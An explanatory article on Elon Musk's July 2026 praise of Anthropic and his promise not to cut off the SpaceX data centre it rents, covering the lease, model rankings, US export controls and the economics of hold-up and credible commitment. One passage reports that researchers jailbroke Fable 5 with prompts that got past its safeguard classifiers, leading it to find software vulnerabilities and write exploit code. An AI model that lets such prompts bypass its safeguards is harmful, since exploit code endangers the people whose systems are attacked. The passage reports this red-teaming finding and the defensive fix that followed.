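# Elon Musk's praise of Anthropic's models and his promise not to cut off its SpaceX computing power

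## What Musk said, and how Anthropic came to rent his computers

On 9 July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, wrote on his social network X that Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, led the field in artificial intelligence. He added that he would never cut the company off from his computers in a way that did it serious harm. Since May Anthropic had rented a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX and used it to serve customers. SpaceX's own AI business sells a rival family of models, Grok.

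He was replying to another X user. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk made a striking reversal in his public stance on Anthropic* and a Chinese report, 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026), both describe that user's argument. The user claimed that SpaceX's AI business now had a model that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic depended completely on computing capacity rented from SpaceX. Musk could therefore kill Anthropic whenever he wanted by ending the arrangement. The dependence alone would give Musk the means to do this. The user presumably mentioned the new model because it would also give him a motive, since customers who lost Anthropic's service could move to a SpaceX product.

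"I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," Musk answered, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported the same afternoon. He called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI". He said no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable", Anthropic's strongest class of models, and that a Mythos 2 would undoubtedly follow soon. He also promised, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly ..."

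The rest of the post, which appears in full in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*, lists precedents in which Musk let rivals or critics use something he owns. Tesla had "open sourced its patents". It had also opened its Supercharger fast-charging stations to all competitors, though it could have kept them as "a walled garden" for its own cars. SpaceX launches satellites for companies that compete with its own satellite business, "with no increase in price or use of unfair terms". Musk added that even his worst enemies could attack him on X. He offered the list as evidence of his character and did not mention a contract.

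Musk said he would not do what the user described, but he did not dispute that he could, or that Anthropic depended on him. The user had compared SpaceX's new model with Opus 4.8, while Musk responded by praising Mythos and Fable, which belong to a more powerful class. His praise is therefore compatible with the user's claim about Opus. His promise was also qualified, so a cut-off that hurt Anthropic only a little, or came slowly enough for it to find other computers, would not clearly break it.

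The Miami Herald and several Asian outlets give the date as 10 July. But the Washington Examiner published its story online at 5:33 p.m. Eastern time on 9 July, so the date was 9 July in American time zones.

### The companies

Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had been research executives at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 (钟, 2026, *马斯克公开承认低估Anthropic，称其"目前显然是AI领域的领先者*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is Anthropic's biggest competitor. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and in the spring of 2026 was suing its leaders in federal court.

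Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it approves, and Fable, a version with added safeguards, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first judged a model of this class too dangerous to release, and that Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, was the first that ordinary customers could use. The US government, worried by reports that Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos, soon imposed export controls, and Anthropic restricted both models worldwide. Fable returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Eight days later, Musk called the two models the best that any company had released.

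SpaceX entered AI in February 2026 by acquiring xAI, the company Musk had started about three years earlier to build Grok. It has since folded xAI into a business called SpaceXAI. That name was in use by early May, though the Washington Examiner places the official rebranding in the week of the July post. Fortune (2026) reported that all eleven of xAI's original co-founders had left by May, and critics kept pointing out that Grok trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

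On 12 June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, and its market value passed $2 trillion. Within days it announced that it was buying Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. On 8 July SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since the listing. Musk, whose company had made AI central to its pitch to investors, made his concession to Anthropic the next day.

### What Anthropic rents

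In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. They measure it in chips, megawatts of electric power or money. The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that can do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them.

AI companies need computing power both to train a model and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. During training, machines process enormous quantities of text and other data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference continues for as long as a company has customers, and needs more computing power as the number of customers grows and as each asks more of the model. Losing training capacity delays a company's next model. If it loses inference capacity and has no spare, it has to ration or refuse users almost at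 once.

The machines that SpaceX rented out in May make up Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in 2024 to train Grok. SpaceXAI's announcement, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), lists more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, and describes the site as fit for both training and inference. Anthropic gave the power as more than 300 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, while SpaceXAI kept a larger site nearby, Colossus 2, for its own work.

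### From "misanthropic and evil" to a lease

For most of the year before the deal, Musk said almost nothing good about Anthropic in public. In September 2025 he said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes" for the company, and he later attacked its character.

Anthropic had cut xAI's engineers off from Claude's newest coding features, and Musk said in January 2026 that this would damage Anthropic's reputation, 新智元 reported. He also conceded that the company had done something special in coding. His own company had therefore lost access to an Anthropic product six months before he promised in July not to cut Anthropic off, though it lost a software tool and not a data centre. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克改口* gives 31 January as the date of his joke about Anthropic's name, which comes from the Greek word for a human being. He wrote that fate loves irony, and that the most ironic outcome for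 a company with that name would be to become the most misanthropic of all.

In February Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors, who valued it at $380 billion. Musk responded by calling its AI "misanthropic and evil" and accusing it of hating whites and Asians, as Free Press Journal's *Your AI Hates Whites, Asians, & Chinese* reported. That month he also accused the company of stealing training data "at massive scale" and wrote that it "hates Western Civilization". In March he asked, "Is there a more hypocritical company than Anthropic?"

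Musk's July post most plainly withdraws his September forecast. The phrase "Clearly wrong about Anthropic" is unspecific, but the next sentence is about who leads in AI. Musk had softened the charge of evil two months earlier, and he said nothing in July about stolen data or hypocrisy. The Miami Herald therefore goes too far in treating the post as a retraction of everything he had said about Anthropic over the year.

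### The agreement of 6 May

Anthropic and SpaceX announced the lease on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic was already short of computing power. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told a developer conference that day that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for ten. This caused what he called "difficulties with compute", which limited how much customers could use Claude. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put the company's annualized revenue above $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

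Customers saw the effect of the lease immediately. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic was doubling subscribers' five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and would no longer lower those limits for individual subscribers at peak hours. It also raised the limits for developers who build on its Opus models. Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1's capacity within the month and said this would directly benefit paying subscribers. That suggests the capacity was mainly for inference, where a sudden loss would show soonest.

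Anthropic listed the lease beside agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of them many times larger, so the X user was wrong to say "completely". Much of that other capacity, however, was not yet in service. The two companies also said that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit.

Anthropic needed computing power badly enough to accept a site with a bad reputation. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recalled that the gas turbines powering Colossus had at first run without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls. He quoted Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centres against their critics: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center."

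Musk wrote in a series of posts that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior members of the Anthropic team, to learn what they did to ensure that Claude was good for humanity, and "was impressed". He said everyone he met was highly competent and cared about doing the right thing. "No one set off my evil detector," he wrote, and so long as they kept examining themselves critically, "Claude will probably be good". After that, he "was ok leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic", he wrote, since SpaceXAI's own training was by then running on Colossus 2.

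That last sentence gives two reasons, a judgement of character and the fact that the building was available. Outside observers attributed the deal almost entirely to the second. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports analysts' view that the deal had little to do with Anthropic as a company and was driven by the prospectus SpaceX was preparing for its share sale. Grok had never used all of Colossus 1's capacity. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. "He's not going to want multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle," Chkaiban said. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cited a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, but cautioned that weak demand and inefficient use could each account for part of the figure.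 Axios also pointed to Musk and Amodei's shared rivalry with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The commercial account explains the timing better. By Musk's own account, the meetings took place only a week before the announcement, and nobody has reported any change at Anthropic between March, when he called it hypocritical, and May. His judgement of the company's character may still be sincere, since an idle data centre gave him a reason to go and look, and he may well have liked what he found. But his good opinion of Anthropic and his interest in its rent began at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from his posts alone whether that opinion would last without the rent.

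In another May post, Musk wrote that SpaceX launches hundreds of satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing" and would likewise provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He used the satellite example again in his July promise, but left out a condition he had attached in May, a right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

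By 11 June, Willison noted, it had emerged that Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI had seemed to be keeping for itself, and that Google had become a customer. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) reports that, according to SpaceX's filing for the share sale, Anthropic's lease costs about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

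Musk kept needling Anthropic after it became his tenant. Business Today (2026) reported that later in May he posted a clip of a chimpanzee using a hammer and nails, with the caption "Humans using Mythos as seen by Mythos". On 26 May he remarked that SpaceXAI was three years old, Anthropic six (it was nearer five) and OpenAI twelve, and suggested that the order might look different in three more years. At the end of June he said that Grok 4.5 had come close to Claude Opus in internal tests and might overtake it, and he promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. The X user's opening claim, that SpaceXAI now had a model to match Opus, was close to what Musk had been saying less than two weeks before.

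## Whether Anthropic's models were the best available

Musk's claim that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable" can be checked, because independent testers had scored most of the models on sale in July. But "Mythos/Fable" refers to two models, and very few people could use one of them on 9 July.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together on 9 June, are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so at first most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus.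 More than 95% of sessions still involved no handover, and Anthropic says Fable performed as well as Mythos in those sessions.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers off, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. TechSpot reported that the programme had begun in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which went to about 150 organisations.

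"Released" therefore describes the public Fable well and Mythos only loosely. This makes little difference for most work, since a claim that holds for Fable should also hold for Mythos, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. It does matter for hacking, because the public could not test Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own trials, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks.

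### The export controls of June 2026

Fable had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using both models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

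Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official who confirmed this, and called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export-control powers this way.

Accounts of the government's motive differ. The Washington Examiner pointed to the suspected Chinese hackers. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics, and traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had "jailbroken" Fable by finding prompts that got around its safeguards. They used these prompts to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

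Anthropic thought this a poor reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had both worries. But Anthropic's account fits the remedy better, because the controls were lifted after a new safeguard was added against the Amazon technique.

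That safeguard was another classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government early access to future models with major security implications, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for the government's own testing. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

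For almost three weeks, the public could not use the model that Musk would soon call unmatched. Access was still limited when he wrote. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners. Under the terms it announced for Fable, subscriptions included the model only until 7 July, after which subscribers had to buy extra credits. Anthropic had said at launch that it would make Fable a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity.

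### The standings on 9 July

The most widely quoted ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. It is a weighted average of scores on several tests. The version in use that month, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described in June, gave half of the weight to "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools: professional office work (20%), jobs done through a computer's command line (16%) and customer service for a bank (14%). The other half included very hard exam questions, scientific programming and factual knowledge.

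Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index, Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. The day before Musk's post, *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported that his new model had entered the index in fourth place with 54.

The Chinese outlet 新智元 correctly reported that Grok 4.5 ranked behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, although the gap was only one point. The Washington Examiner wrote instead that Artificial Analysis considered Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model". That claim may come from the index's office-work test, where Grok ranked directly below Opus 4.8 and apparently ahead of GPT-5.5.

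The scores also support much of what the X user had said about Grok, including that it could compete with Opus. Grok scored two points below Opus 4.8 and cost far less to run, about $0.31 per task on the index compared with $1.80 for Opus. But it scored six points below Fable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day of Musk's post. The Trump administration had asked the company in June to hold back the wide release for a federal review, the Examiner reported. A strong rival to Fable had therefore existed before the post but had not been widely released. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, a score of 59, which cut Fable's lead over the best model from any other company from five points to one. Fable lost its lead in programming on the firm's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside programming tools. GPT-5.6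 Sol scored 80, Fable 77 and Grok 4.5 76.

A second measure gives Musk's claim less support. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models over time. In data Epoch published in the summer, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The two were tied, because the margins of error run from about 158 to 169 for Fable and from about 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 158.3. Artificial Analysis had compared Fable with the ordinary GPT-5.5, which probably explains part of the difference between the rankings. An older Grok, the 4.3 Beta, scored 148.9 on Epoch's index, but that is a poor guide to Grok 4.5, which Artificial Analysis placed 16 points above Grok 4.3 on its own scale.

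In July, Musk could fairly call Anthropic the leader, since it was first on one index and level with OpenAI on the other. His stronger claim, that nobody had released a model as good, went somewhat beyond the evidence. It was true on the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic led comfortably until GPT-5.6 came out and barely afterwards. On Epoch's index, OpenAI had matched Fable with a model released in April, almost seven weeks before Fable.

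### "Mythos 2" and the standings since

Anthropic has not released anything called Mythos 2. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), the next public model of the class, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, less than eight weeks after Musk predicted that a successor would be ready soon. It was modestly better than Fable 5, scoring 53 against 50 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis was then using. On Epoch's scale it gained about three points, roughly the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

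Musk's forecast came true within two months if he meant the next, better model of the class. The whole number suggests he meant a new generation, which had not arrived by early December. The forecast was safe either way, since Anthropic had written in its June launch post that more capable models were coming within months.

Artificial Analysis has revised its index repeatedly since July. The scores below can therefore be compared across a row but not down a column.

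| Date (2026) | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | SpaceXAI's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Grok 4.5: 54 |
| 17 July | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | Grok 4.5: 54 |
| 12 August | Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Grok 4.6: 61 |
| September | Fable 5.1: 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | 47 or lower |
| 27 October | Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | 50 or lower |
| 17 November | Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | no score given |

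SpaceXAI came closest in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model and one point behind Fable 5, which scored 62. Anthropic's Opus 5 had already narrowly passed Fable on the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 nearly equalled Fable on a programming test by the toolmaker Cursor, at less than half the cost per task.

Musk's claim would have been wrong in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 came out, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found the two models tied, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. Epoch scored Astra higher, 166 to 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, attributed this lead partly to Astra's record score in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 still led 167 to 164 in software engineering.

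The September tie is also a reason to be cautious about small gaps. Le Recul noted that other comparisons still showed Anthropic ahead by 66 to 61. Those comparisons used the previous version of the index, and a change in the choice of tests had removed the five-point lead. Fable's lead over GPT-5.5 in July was also five points.

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index again on 27 October. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of it, which makes it harder for a model to score well by having seen the questions in training. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so no Grok model can have scored above 50.

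Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.2 released on 9 November according to Voss (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*. Fable 5.2's score of 65 is the highest on the current index, but the model is slow and very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, against a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models.

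The nearest competitor is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 62. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, and Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which is slightly better. Astra beats Fable 5.2 on some tests, including one of scientific research and one of planning and acting in the physical world.

Other testers are less sure that Anthropic is ahead. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". Epoch's index has the same two models at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that when Epoch tried both on its own staff's work, neither met the standard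 it expects of an employee.

Musk's claim is about as defensible now as it was in July. Fable 5.2 leads the best-known index by three points, but a buyer who cares about price, or whose work resembles the GDPx tasks, could reasonably prefer OpenAI's model. Grok has fallen further behind since July, when it was close to Opus 4.8. By late October it was at least eight points behind Anthropic's best model and seven behind OpenAI's, so customers who lost Claude and wanted the strongest replacement would have had more reason to go to OpenAI.

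## Four readings of the promise

If most customers who lost Claude would go to OpenAI, Musk has less to gain from cutting Anthropic off than the X user supposed. He might still do it, or use the possibility as leverage. Commentators on the lease give four accounts of his position. Several spoke in May, just after the companies announced the deal, so they were judging the lease rather than Musk's July promise.

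### The owner of the machines decides

The X user's argument relies on the fact that Anthropic uses SpaceX's computers to serve its customers. Computing capacity is scarce, so Anthropic could not replace a large block of it within days, and customers would suffer long before a court could order SpaceX to switch the machines back on. SpaceX can therefore do Anthropic grave damage whenever Musk chooses, whatever the contract says.

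Andrew Moore, who once headed Google Cloud's AI business and now runs the defence company Lovelace AI, accepts most of this. Whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now", he told Roytburg. But he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead, so he did not conclude that SpaceX could kill it. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) supports the premise about scarcity in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculating that SpaceX could leave the agreements in spring 2027, before the replacement capacity arrives.

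This is a claim about what Musk can do. Someone could accept all of it and still believe his promise.

### Musk does not treat rivals this way

Musk himself argues from the precedents he listed in his post. He says he chose to share his patents, chargers and rockets with competitors, and that Anthropic can therefore expect the same treatment.

The satellite launches are his best example because they involve a rival that, much like Anthropic, pays SpaceX for a service it continues to need. If the record is as he describes it, his argument is strong, because a habit of fair dealing would protect Anthropic even in situations that a contract's drafters did not foresee.

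### His interests restrain him

On a third view, Musk's character hardly matters, because cutting Anthropic off would cost SpaceX too much. Antoine Chkaiban, the New Street Research analyst who said that Musk would not want his GPUs sitting idle, explained the reasoning to Roytburg. SpaceX has already paid for the data centre, and its only large running cost is electricity, so most of the rent is profit. An empty data centre would earn nothing. The contract also requires SpaceX to give notice, so it could not lawfully cut Anthropic off on impulse.

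SpaceX may also have had little use for Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX's interest in renting has since grown. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned his engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, while Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity.

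### A post binds nobody

Sceptics point out that a post on X is not a term of the lease. They add that if Musk's goodwill comes from the rent, it will last only as long as SpaceX wants the money, and the promise will not protect Anthropic after that.

The French technology site Begeek took this view five days after the promise. Its article *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) argues that the real subject is the size of the payment. An earlier piece in the newsletter Platformer, *Did xAI just concede the AI race?*, takes a similar view of the lease, arguing that Musk had many reasons to make the deal but would not have made it if he were ahead. A sceptic could add that he might therefore want the computers back if Grok caught up.

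Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. Most of his doubt was about Musk. "He can change his mind," Munster told Roytburg, adding that the provisions of the deal mattered less than the person running it. The remaining 20% also includes the chance that Anthropic leaves, so it is not an estimate of a hostile cut-off alone.

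Munster's worry that Musk may be unsteady is a problem for the third view as well as for Musk's own. Chkaiban's reasoning assumes that Musk will act in his own interest, and if Munster is right, he might not.

### What the wording rules out

Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly". On a loose reading, he meant that a cut-off would hurt Anthropic badly, so he would never do it. On a strict reading, he ruled out only the harmful cut-offs and remained free to make others. In July the difference was small, because Anthropic was so short of capacity that almost any cut-off would have hurt. The difference grows as Anthropic finds other suppliers, because the strict reading then rules out fewer cut-offs.

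Musk did not define "badly" either. The economist Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that when keeping a promise is a matter of degree, the parties may have to agree on an arbitrary limit so that everyone can tell whether someone has broken the promise. For example, Musk could have promised a year's warning. Without such a limit, Anthropic could say it was badly hurt, SpaceX could disagree, and outsiders would have trouble deciding who was right.

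The words "even as a competitor" rule out rivalry as a reason to cut Anthropic off. They leave open other reasons, such as unpaid rent, a government order or the harm to humanity that Musk had mentioned in May.

SpaceX could reduce or end Anthropic's access in several ways, and the promise treats them differently.

An immediate shut-off would break the promise on either reading, for as long as Anthropic serves many of its customers from these machines.

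Ending the lease on notice is harder to judge. It would break the promise if Anthropic could not find replacement computing power before the notice ran out, but otherwise it probably would not. In a shortage, 90 days' notice may be too short. SpaceX could therefore comply with the contract and still break Musk's word, so the promise, if he means it, gives Anthropic protection that the lease does not.

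Non-renewal falls outside the promise. The lease runs into 2029, and letting it expire on a date known years in advance would not be cutting Anthropic off in the ordinary sense. Musk has since been relaxed about Anthropic leaving earlier, though that would be Anthropic's choice. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that in November he responded to news that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027 by saying SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, though he thought the opposite might happen.

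Musk's promise not to cut Anthropic off does not rule out raising its price. But he boasted in the same post that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites "with no increase in price", and a steep rise for Anthropic would contradict that picture of how he treats competitors. The promise also gives Anthropic some indirect protection against a price rise. Anthropic would agree to pay more only if it feared something worse, such as a cut-off, and it has less reason to fear that if it believes Musk.

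The promise also does not cover slower delivery or lower priority. SpaceX was still handing over new capacity to Anthropic in the autumn and could connect the machines later than planned. It could also repair Anthropic's machines last, or cut their power first when electricity ran short. Either could harm Anthropic considerably, and Anthropic might be unable to prove that SpaceX had acted deliberately, since data centres have delays and faults anyway.

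Schelling thought that applying pressure gradually was often more effective than threatening one dramatic act. His example is a landlord, who gets tenants out more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them. Musk's promise most clearly covers an immediate shut-off, which would be his most conspicuous and probably most expensive option. It does not cover slower methods, which he could more easily carry out and deny.

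### Hold-up

Most of these methods would be more useful for bargaining than for destroying Anthropic. Economists call it a "hold-up" when one party to a deal later exploits the other's costly dependence to get better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with the example of a printing press.

A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can refuse to pay the full rent, and the owner does better to accept anything above $3,500 than to lose the publisher. So $2,000 of the daily rent is at risk. Klein and colleagues call this sum an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one customer and that the customer can therefore take.

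The owner can do the same to the publisher, who may have no other press at short notice. He might demand more than $5,500 and blame breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which the publisher would find hard to disprove in court. He might even threaten to remove the press in breach of the contract. Klein and colleagues consider this illegal threat credible because even a short stoppage costs a newspaper a great deal. Their argument is the best theoretical support for the X user's view, since it explains why an enforceable contract may not be enough protection.

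They also noticed that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. Inference is like the newspaper because users want answers immediately. Training is a little more like the book. SpaceX therefore has more power over Anthropic if Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve customers than if it uses the same chips to train its next model.

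The economist Oliver Williamson developed a more general account, which he summarised in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). He argued that every complex contract has gaps because people cannot foresee everything. The gaps do little harm when the goods are generic, because a dissatisfied buyer or seller can go elsewhere. They become dangerous when the two sides have made investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. Each side then depends on the other, and a large change in circumstances may tempt one of them to stop cooperating.

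AI chips are fairly generic, and many companies would want the ones in Memphis. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a June letter in which SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a motive for writing this, because it was arguing that it did not depend substantially on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the agreements. If the statement is accurate, it weakens the view that self-interest restrains Musk, because SpaceX would have a strong interest in having a tenant, but not necessarily Anthropic.

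The chips are generic, so Claude could run in other companies' data centres. That helps Anthropic much less while chips are scarce, because those data centres may be full. A shortage strengthens SpaceX's position, since it could easily rent Colossus 1 to another customer and Anthropic would find it hard to replace.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

Anthropic would have less reason to fear a hold-up if Musk had made his promise expensive to break. Schelling gave the example of a buyer who makes his statement true by giving up his freedom to act otherwise. The buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and he tells the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because anyone would say the same. But if the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, he would lose by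 paying $17,000, and the seller can see that.

The same method works for reassurance. Schelling points out that nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments of this sort, which two parties exchange to protect a relationship, from threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage. He used the word "hostage" for something valuable that a party loses by breaking its word. A large penalty payable to Anthropic would be a hostage, but Musk's post did not offer one.

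His post did put his reputation at risk, which Schelling regarded as a strong means of commitment and sometimes the only one available. For this to work, the public has to know what someone promised and what he did. Musk's promise was very public, but he left "badly" vague, so a breach would be hard to establish. Schelling adds that people can strengthen a commitment by staking a principle or precedent on it, as Musk did by citing the patents, the Superchargers and the launches. If he crippled Anthropic, satellite companies that rely on his rockets would have reason to wonder whether he would treat them the same way.

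So the sceptics go too far if they mean that Musk could break the promise in his post without any consequences. But the consequences might be small, since he had already changed his mind about Anthropic in public without obvious harm to himself.

Lost business is a more dependable penalty. Klein and colleagues argued that companies often keep their agreements because they would lose more in future orders than they could gain by cheating. This deterrent fails if both sides know when their dealings will end, because in the last period there are no future orders to lose. It can still work if cheating would hurt the company's reputation with other customers. SpaceX has at least one other large computing customer, Google, and would like more.

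### When a threat to cut off is believable

The figures in this example are invented. An owner rents machines to a tenant for 100 a month and spends 10 a month running them. The lease has twelve months left, so keeping the tenant will earn the owner 12 × 90 = 1,080. The owner now demands a higher rent and threatens to switch the machines off. Losing them would cost the tenant 2,000.

If the tenant refuses, the owner must either keep the old rent or carry out the threat. The threat is believable if carrying it out would earn the owner more than keeping the old rent.

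| What the owner can expect after a cut-off | Keep the tenant | Cut it off | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three idle months, then a new tenant at 80 | 1,080 | 9 × 70 = 630 | No |
| A new tenant at once, at 105 | 1,080 | 12 × 95 = 1,140 | Yes |
| Three idle months and a new tenant at 80, plus 500 from the old tenant's customers, who move to the owner's rival product | 1,080 | 630 + 500 = 1,130 | Yes |
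| The same, but breaking a promise costs the owner 200 | 1,080 | 1,130 − 200 = 930 | No |

The table omits the tenant's loss of 2,000 because it doesn't affect what the owner would prefer to do. The loss only limits how much extra the tenant would pay to avoid a cut-off if it believed the threat. The X user's argument is mostly about this number. Chkaiban's is about the first row, where the owner hurts himself by emptying the building. SpaceX's letter to the SEC suggests something closer to the second row. In the third row, the owner gains from the tenant's lost customers. SpaceX would gain this way only if Anthropic's lost customers chose Grok over OpenAI's models. In the last row, a promise that costs nothing to break subtracts nothing, while one that is expensive to break may subtract enough that the threat is no longer credible.

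A supplier who can credibly threaten to cut off a customer seldom has to do it, because the customer pays to keep access. Musk could therefore keep his promise and still profit from Anthropic's fear that he would break it.

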